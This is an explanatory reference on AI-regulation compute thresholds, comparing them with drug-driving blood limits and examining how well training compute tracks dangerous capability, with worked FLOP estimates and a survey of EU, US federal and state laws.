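# Training-compute thresholds and capability tests in AI regulation, compared with drug-driving limits

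## What does it mean to regulate an input in place of the danger?

A training-compute threshold brings an AI model under regulation once its developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it. A drug-driving limit makes it an offence to drive with more than a set concentration of a drug in the blood. Both use a common legal technique. Lawmakers want to control a danger that is hard for officials to observe, so they regulate something measurable that tends to accompany it. The alternative is to test for the danger directly, by examining what the model can do or how well the driver can function. The comparison between driving law and AI law is this reference's own, except where the text names a source for it.

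The British government's page *Drugs and driving* states that driving with illegal drugs in your blood above the legal limits is an offence "even if they have not affected your driving". Nobody has to show that the driver swerved or reacted slowly. According to *Don't Put Drugs in the Driving Seat*, a page from the road-safety campaign THINK!, the government set the limits low, just high enough to rule out accidental exposure such as passive smoking, so a person can be over the limit long after the effects have worn off.

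The European Union's AI Act presumes that an AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, and the usual unit for counting training compute.) The company developing the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model and assess its risks. These duties can begin before anyone has asked the model to do anything dangerous.

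The target of a rule is the danger that lawmakers want to control, here impaired driving or dangerous AI capability. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of the target. In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats compute as one of several inputs to AI capability. A legal line on any such input, whether compute or money, is an input threshold. A capability trigger is a rule that applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the AI company Anthropic's own safety policy, which requires extra safeguards if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear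 weapons.

Driving law makes a similar distinction. A per se limit makes it an offence to drive with a drug concentration above a given level, whether or not the driver is impaired, while an impairment offence requires proof that the driver's ability was reduced. Britain has both, and its police can check for impairment with roadside exercises such as walking in a straight line.

### From compute to risk

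The case for regulating compute rests on three correlations, which Heim and Koessler (2024) set out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, partly because people can misuse their capabilities and partly because more people come to rely on them. All three correlations are imperfect. Some capabilities appear to jump as loss gradually falls, and risk depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious people want to use it and how well prepared society is for an attack.

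Each imperfect link weakens the overall correlation between compute and risk. If, for illustration, each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each link were independent, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler give no such figure, but they also conclude that the relationship is weak, calling compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

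A lawmaker can set a threshold at more than one point on this chain. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish compute thresholds, capability thresholds (capability triggers, in the terms used here) and risk thresholds. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold is the right choice in principle because it concerns the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to apply one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and rely on capability thresholds for decisions about training and release. They give compute thresholds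 the smaller role of identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny.

On this account, capability is also a proxy for risk, though a closer one than compute. Similarly, impaired driving matters because it causes crashes, but an impaired driver may still get home without one. Testing for capability or impairment is therefore more direct than setting a limit on compute or drug concentration, but it still measures a proxy.

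Researchers disagree about how far regulators can rely on the first link. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts them into those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid thresholds because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and those who would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

### Why lawmakers choose proxies anyway

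Legal scholars have long discussed this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed legal result to particular facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to decide afterwards what the duty required. Per se limits and compute thresholds are rules. An offence of driving while unfit is closer to a standard, and so is a capability trigger that depends on whether a model would "significantly" help a weapon-maker.

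Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observes that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same question comes up often. This makes a rule a good fit for drug-driving, where police face the question at the roadside every night. It suits AI less well, because only a few well-funded companies train the largest models, and a regulator could in principle study each model separately.

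The argument for a compute rule therefore depends on how hard it would be to study each model separately. Working out compute is mostly multiplication. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that full speed, a developer would need roughly 53,000 such chips to reach 10^25 operations in a week. Finding out whether the finished model could help somebody build a biological weapon takes specialists, deep access to the model and information that may be sensitive for national security. The Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that different evaluators may reach different answers, and that proving a model lacks a capability is far harder than proving it has one.

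Regulators can also apply a compute threshold earlier than a capability test, which needs a model to test. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, so a law can require protection against theft while training is still under way. Blood limits have no such advantage over tests of behaviour, since police can take a blood sample and watch a driver walk a line on the same night.

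Another attraction of regulating an input is that developers can know in advance which side of the line a model will fall on. Drivers usually can't tell in advance whether they will be over a drug limit. The British government's guidance page *Drug driving* does not say what dose would put a person over the limit, because people metabolise drugs at different rates and food and drink change the result. A laboratory can apply the limit precisely, but a driver can be sure of obeying it only by taking none of the drug.

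A blood limit does make drug-driving easier to prove. A government blog post, also titled *Drug driving* (2015), announced that the new limits of March 2015 would make it easier for police to catch and convict drug drivers. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022), a study of offences that punish one kind of conduct in order to reach another, lists easier proof among the benefits of fixed lines such as 55 miles per hour or a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. It also points out that a fixed number leaves the police less discretion, and so less room to abuse it. A fixed limit also takes the judgement away from the driver, who may sincerely believe that he is fine to drive when he is intoxicated. Money can similarly distort an AI company's judgement. Koessler and colleagues note that a company has strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable after finding it, and that a threshold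 set beforehand makes this harder.

Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses dangerous ones, and a rule built on a proxy will usually be both. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules for advanced AI with broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. The EU's law uses a number to decide which companies have the heavier duties, but the duties themselves, such as assessing and mitigating "systemic risks", are much more open-ended.

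### Filters and verdicts

How much a proxy's errors matter depends on what happens to the people and models it catches. A threshold is a filter if crossing it only leads to further examination, and a verdict if crossing it by itself settles guilt, prohibition or permission. British police screen drivers for cannabis and cocaine with a roadside saliva kit, which is a filter because a blood or urine test follows. The laboratory then applies a per se limit to the blood, which is a verdict for anyone without a medical defence. A conviction brings a driving ban of at least a year and possibly prison.

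Three quantities describe how well a threshold sorts cases. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and a threshold has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
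|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The threshold flags 170 cases, of which 80 are dangerous, so its positive predictive value is 80/170, or 47%. It is this low, even though both accuracy figures seemed respectable, because harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a small error rate among them still produces many false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were dangerous, the same threshold would flag 8 of them along with 99 harmless ones, and its positive predictive value would be about 7%.

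This threshold might work quite well as a filter. Only 170 of the 1,000 cases need closer examination, and the 90 harmless ones among them lose some time and money before someone clears them. The 20 dangerous cases it missed are the greater worry, because nobody will look at them again unless something else draws attention to them. If the same threshold served as a verdict, it would punish 90 people who had endangered no one. A filter therefore needs high sensitivity above all, while a verdict that carries punishment needs very high specificity. People will still weigh the errors differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about thresholds for auditing AI companies, which must trade off burdening safe companies with needless audits against leaving dangerous ones with too little scrutiny.

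These figures are invented. To get real ones, someone has to validate the threshold by checking it against an independent measure of the danger. That requires knowing which cases were dangerous.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. They would use compute to decide which models get evaluated, and base most decisions about safeguards on the results. Other fields already do something similar. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and only then studies the risk in depth.

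Criminal lawyers have pressed the objection to verdicts hardest. Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, argue that proxy offences create a mismatch between how blameworthy people are and how much the law punishes them. Bystranowski and Mungan report a sharper version from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. If the proxy conduct proves the real wrong beyond reasonable doubt, the state can prosecute that wrong and does not need the proxy offence; otherwise, the proxy offence lets the state avoid the burden of proof. A threshold with a positive predictive value of 47% plainly does not meet that standard, so punishing people for crossing it would avoid the burden of proof.

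In Bystranowski and Mungan's economic view, a proxy offence can be worth having if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the harmless conduct it deters or punishes. Lawmakers can improve that balance by letting defendants prove that they were not doing what the law is meant to prevent. British drug-driving law has a limited defence of this kind for patients who take a prescribed medicine as advised and are fit to drive. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Such provisions make a threshold somewhat less like a verdict and more like a filter, though the person or company that crossed it must still raise the point.

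### Goodhart's law

A threshold that sorts cases well on the day it becomes law may sort them badly later, because people now have a reason to stay on the right side of it. This effect is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" here means a thing people aim at, whereas elsewhere in this reference it means the danger behind the rule.) The paper's mathematical results suggest that this version is too sweeping. The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how the gap between proxy and goal behaves, especially on how often that gap is extremely large.

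How well a proxy works also depends on why it is correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, summarises a classification of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In one, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Compute is fairly safe from this problem because it helps to produce capability. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods will get a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

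Deliberate gaming is another of the mechanisms, and compute thresholds are more exposed to it than drug-driving limits. For example, a developer can train a model below the threshold and then let it use more computation when it answers questions, a stage known as inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every regime in its survey attaches duties to training compute and none attaches them to inference compute. Similarly, the British drug-driving limits apply only to named drugs, so a driver could switch to one that is not listed, and the police would then have to rely on the impairment offence.

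A proxy can also become less accurate without anyone trying to evade the rule. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers get more capability from a given amount of compute, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than circumvention, but it leaves the regulator with the same problem, because the threshold no longer corresponds to the level of capability it did when it was set.

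## Which AI laws use a training-compute threshold, and for what?

The European Union's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models at a given time) all use a training-compute threshold. So did a US executive order that President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025. Heim and Koessler also found training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" in an early draft of a Chinese law. In the American and European measures, the threshold determines which developers must notify a government, test their models or publish safety documents. None of these measures forbids a developer to release a model merely because it exceeds the threshold.

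### How developers estimate training compute

One way to estimate training compute uses the model's size and the amount of training data. A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, so training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens.

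For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. If this model used 40 billion per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

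The other method starts from the hardware, as in Heim and Koessler's example of the A100 chip. A realistic estimate also has to allow for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. If A100s averaged 40% of their top speed, 20,000 of them would need about five and a half months to train the 400-billion-parameter model. This method is useful to outsiders such as cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if they know nothing about the model.

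There is no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30% corresponds to only about two months of growth. An error of that size could still matter a good deal to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

### Thresholds in American law

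President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what they had found in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. These models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them.

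In its last days, the Biden administration also used 10^26 in an export-control rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the rule was meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind this rule too.

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill, archived online in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have prohibited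 releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his objection that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was concerned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

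California did enact SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 but drops the condition about training cost, and it places heavier duties on companies with more revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, notify the state of certain safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and give the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

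CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, but under the law's text, a developer that meets only the compute condition still has the lighter duties. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's compute threshold therefore leads to capability triggers that the developer writes itself.

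New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has the same test as California's law. An earlier version was closer to SB 1047, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS attributes this provision to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Legislators later removed it, probably because it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

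AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. CSIS gives no compute figure for the Illinois law, SB 315, but describes its duties as similar to those in California and New York, with an added requirement for third-party evaluation. A Massachusetts bill uses California's test, while a Michigan bill uses spending on compute instead of the number of operations.

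| Measure | Status | Compute line | Financial condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025 | 10^25 | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
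| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Publish a report on each model and report incidents; large developers also need a risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |

### The EU's presumption

The EU sets lower thresholds than the American states and uses them differently. According to CSIS, basic duties concerning technical documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 FLOP. Heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but the company can try to rebut this presumption.

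When a company notifies the European Commission of a model, it can include arguments for exempting the model from the systemic-risk duties. It has to show that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties stay in place. A developer might try this with a model that took a lot of compute to train but can do only a narrow range of things.

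The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users as well as its compute. A rebuttal can release a harmless model that the threshold caught, and a designation can bring in a dangerous one that it missed. Designation is harder to use. A company above the threshold has good reason to submit evidence that its model is safe, but a company below it has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to discover the danger some other way.

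SB 53 has no equivalent of either provision. A developer over 10^26 can't escape its duties by showing that its model is harmless, and no official can add a model that falls below the threshold. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. An earlier draft of the bill told the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if less well-resourced developers became dangerous. CSIS likens this to the EU's power of designation, but it was much weaker, because the attorney general could not have extended the rules to more developers without a new law. CSIS's comparison, which also includes the New York and Illinois laws, reports a direct power of designation only in the EU.

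California instead requires an annual review. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, including the compute threshold, to keep up with frontier AI. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These considerations favour keeping a compute threshold even if another measure would track danger better. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold requires a vote of the legislature. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have reset the threshold itself from 2027, and in the EU the Commission can raise or lower it.

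### What counts towards the total?

A legal threshold for training compute needs a rule about which stages of training to count. Developers begin with pre-training, a long run on a very large and general body of data. They then improve the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They may also use an existing model to write some of the training data, known as synthetic data.

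The EU counts the widest range of activities. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, includes compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but does not mention synthetic data.

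Counting synthetic data can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, using data that includes 5 trillion tokens generated by an existing 400-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing those tokens took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Including that compute raises the total from below the EU's 10^25 threshold to 1.2 × 10^25, so the EU's presumption applies.

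Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training compute, so a threshold that also counted fine-tuning would have no empirical basis. They also consider such a threshold impractical, because many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They expected leaving out fine-tuning to make little difference, since it usually added about 1% to pre-training compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14%.

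This last argument is weaker now, because developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since Heim and Koessler made it in 2024. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model would exceed California's threshold under the state's counting rule but not under theirs. They also acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That seems a good reason not to ignore these stages, although some of the improvements take so little compute that any counting rule would miss them.

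Compute thresholds also help determine who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that lightly adapts another company's frontier model appears not to qualify as one.

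Under all these rules, developers calculate their own training compute. The EU's rules require developers above the threshold to notify the government, as did the executive order. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish a model's training compute, though the report that accompanies a new model must include its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things. Outsiders therefore have to rely on estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute for the company's Claude models had typically been too high.

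### Why begin with compute?

Heim and Koessler think compute has other advantages as a first filter besides being easy to calculate and available early. A cloud company can confirm the figure without revealing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also automatically leaves out most small companies and university researchers. A threshold based on the number of users would come too late, since nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release.

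Heim and Koessler think the threshold should mainly be used to show regulators who is building potentially dangerous models and to make those companies devote enough resources to understanding the risks. They think it could also justify some precautions, provided that a company can drop any that prove unnecessary. They judged the executive order and the EU's Act mostly consistent with this approach. California's requirement that large developers have a risk framework also fits it fairly well, since the company's own assessments determine which precautions it takes.

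Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the SB 1047 veto, argues that without a threshold, a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have to demand expensive tests of every new model. It says this would hurt start-ups most, and that thousands of the tests would be on models nobody had reason to fear. The article concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute threshold would miss. It favours raising the threshold slowly, whenever the models above it turn out to be harmless, so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply.

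Heim and Koessler are less certain which way the threshold should move. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower it. But cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings more companies over a fixed threshold, including some with modest resources. Regulators might also raise it if they learn that the models just above it pose little risk.

### How many models will cross each line?

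Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a fixed compute threshold would cover. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023 collected by the research group Epoch AI.

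| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year, so a regulator who hired enough staff for 30 models would soon have too few. A relative threshold would avoid this. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year, according to the median forecast. But developers would find it harder to predict whether the law covered them, because the threshold would depend on their competitors' training runs.

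Each law may cover fewer or more models than these figures suggest. The figures may be too high because some of the models may be available only in China, and the EU's rules may not apply to image and video generators. They may also be too low, because the EU's rules might cover companies that modify existing models, and Epoch AI's database, which includes only notable models, probably misses some others.

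The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. CSIS reported that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models above that line and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That total of about 18 above 10^25 is lower than Kumar and Manning's count a year earlier, so the two counts must differ in what they include. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. At least one leading company has therefore been improving its models without often crossing California's line.

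### The dispute over a federal line

The United States has no federal compute threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and engage an independent evaluator.

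Anthropic wants more than the state laws require. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough, and that governments need legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The framework's compute threshold is based on Anthropic's current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and its financial conditions are meant to limit the duties to very large developers.

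In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop a model's release if the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals.

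David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill almost at once. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks renewed his objection after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed to Congress again at the end of November in a letter reported in Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then reach developers of much weaker ones. Because the cost of complying is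 largely fixed, rich companies could absorb it more easily than their smaller competitors, and a safety law could end up protecting companies like Anthropic from competition.

Sacks's objection would be strong against a law that used a 10^25 threshold alone. Anthropic's framework also sets financial conditions, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. In this respect the proposal is less strict than SB 53, which imposes some duties on every developer above 10^26, whatever its revenue. The financial conditions answer Sacks's objection only if the bill keeps them.

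Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks's remarks, also weakens the claim that the frontier is a hundred times above the threshold. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a federal threshold at that level would not have covered most of a leading company's releases that year. Some other models may well have used 10^27, but a developer evidently doesn't need that much to compete with them.

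Sacks has a better point about the long run. Kumar and Manning forecast that well over a hundred models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. If they are right, the compute condition will exclude fewer and fewer developers, and coverage will depend mostly on the financial conditions. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but AI companies' revenues can grow much faster than prices, so more of them may cross it every year. A company with that much revenue can probably afford to test its models, though it may still be much smaller than the rivals it is trying to catch.

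A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could override the three state frontier laws for three years, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals. It wants a government agency to review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. It also thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case the law might need a threshold based on capabilities.

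## How closely does training compute track dangerous capability?

Training compute predicts general ability well among models built with similar methods at about the same time, but much less well when the methods differ. Developers have changed their methods a great deal since the US government first chose 10^26 operations as a threshold in 2023. Dangerous skills are even harder to predict from compute, because most research on the effects of compute measures how well models predict text or score on general tests.

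### What scaling laws predict

The evidence for a link starts with scaling laws. By training many models with different amounts of compute, researchers found that a language model's loss, here its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. In its simplest form, the curve is a power law:

loss = a × compute^(−b)

Researchers fit the constants a and b to their data. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.79. Developers can fit such a curve to a series of small, cheap models and use it to predict a large model's loss.

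Lower loss has accompanied gains in at least one potentially dangerous skill, cybersecurity, as well as in reasoning and mathematics (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). But loss is an average over a large body of text. Passages about growing a virus, for example, make up a tiny part of that text, so a model could learn a lot about the subject with almost no effect on the average.

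Skills can also appear more suddenly than loss falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The constant s sets how steep the curve is. As s × (capability − difficulty) goes from −3 to 0 to 3, the predicted score goes from 5% to 50% to 95%. So a series of models that improves steadily will fail nearly everything on a hard test for a while, then fairly quickly pass most of it. A regulator who could predict capability perfectly from compute would still need to know how difficult the dangerous task was.

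The relationship between loss and capability may be changing. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The rise in capability scores did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers have not agreed on why.

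### Comparing models by their compute

Ho and colleagues used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within a family of models that share the same training recipe, such as one generation of Meta's Llama models, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. They estimate that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units on average. The best models available were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold difference in compute equals roughly eight months of that progress. A twofold difference equals only about two and a half months, which a better training method could easily outweigh.

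*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of the differences in performance among frontier models to training compute. However, the compute behind those models grew about 5,000-fold over the period of the data, and compute is bound to have a large effect across so wide a range. The paper also attributes 14–18% of performance differences among language models to the company that made them, and finds large gaps in how efficiently developers use compute. Models near a legal threshold differ much less in compute, so differences in method matter more there.

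### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute. Efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

Estimates for language models are higher. Ho and colleagues first used three Llama families to estimate how much capability extra compute buys. They then looked at how much more capable frontier models had become each year than their compute alone would predict. That gain was 0.297 units a year, and their compute coefficient was 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so the annual improvement in efficiency was:

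e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because estimates of the value of compute differed between the Llama families. When the researchers tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

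If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The two-year figure is below both California's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's of 10^25.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
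| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

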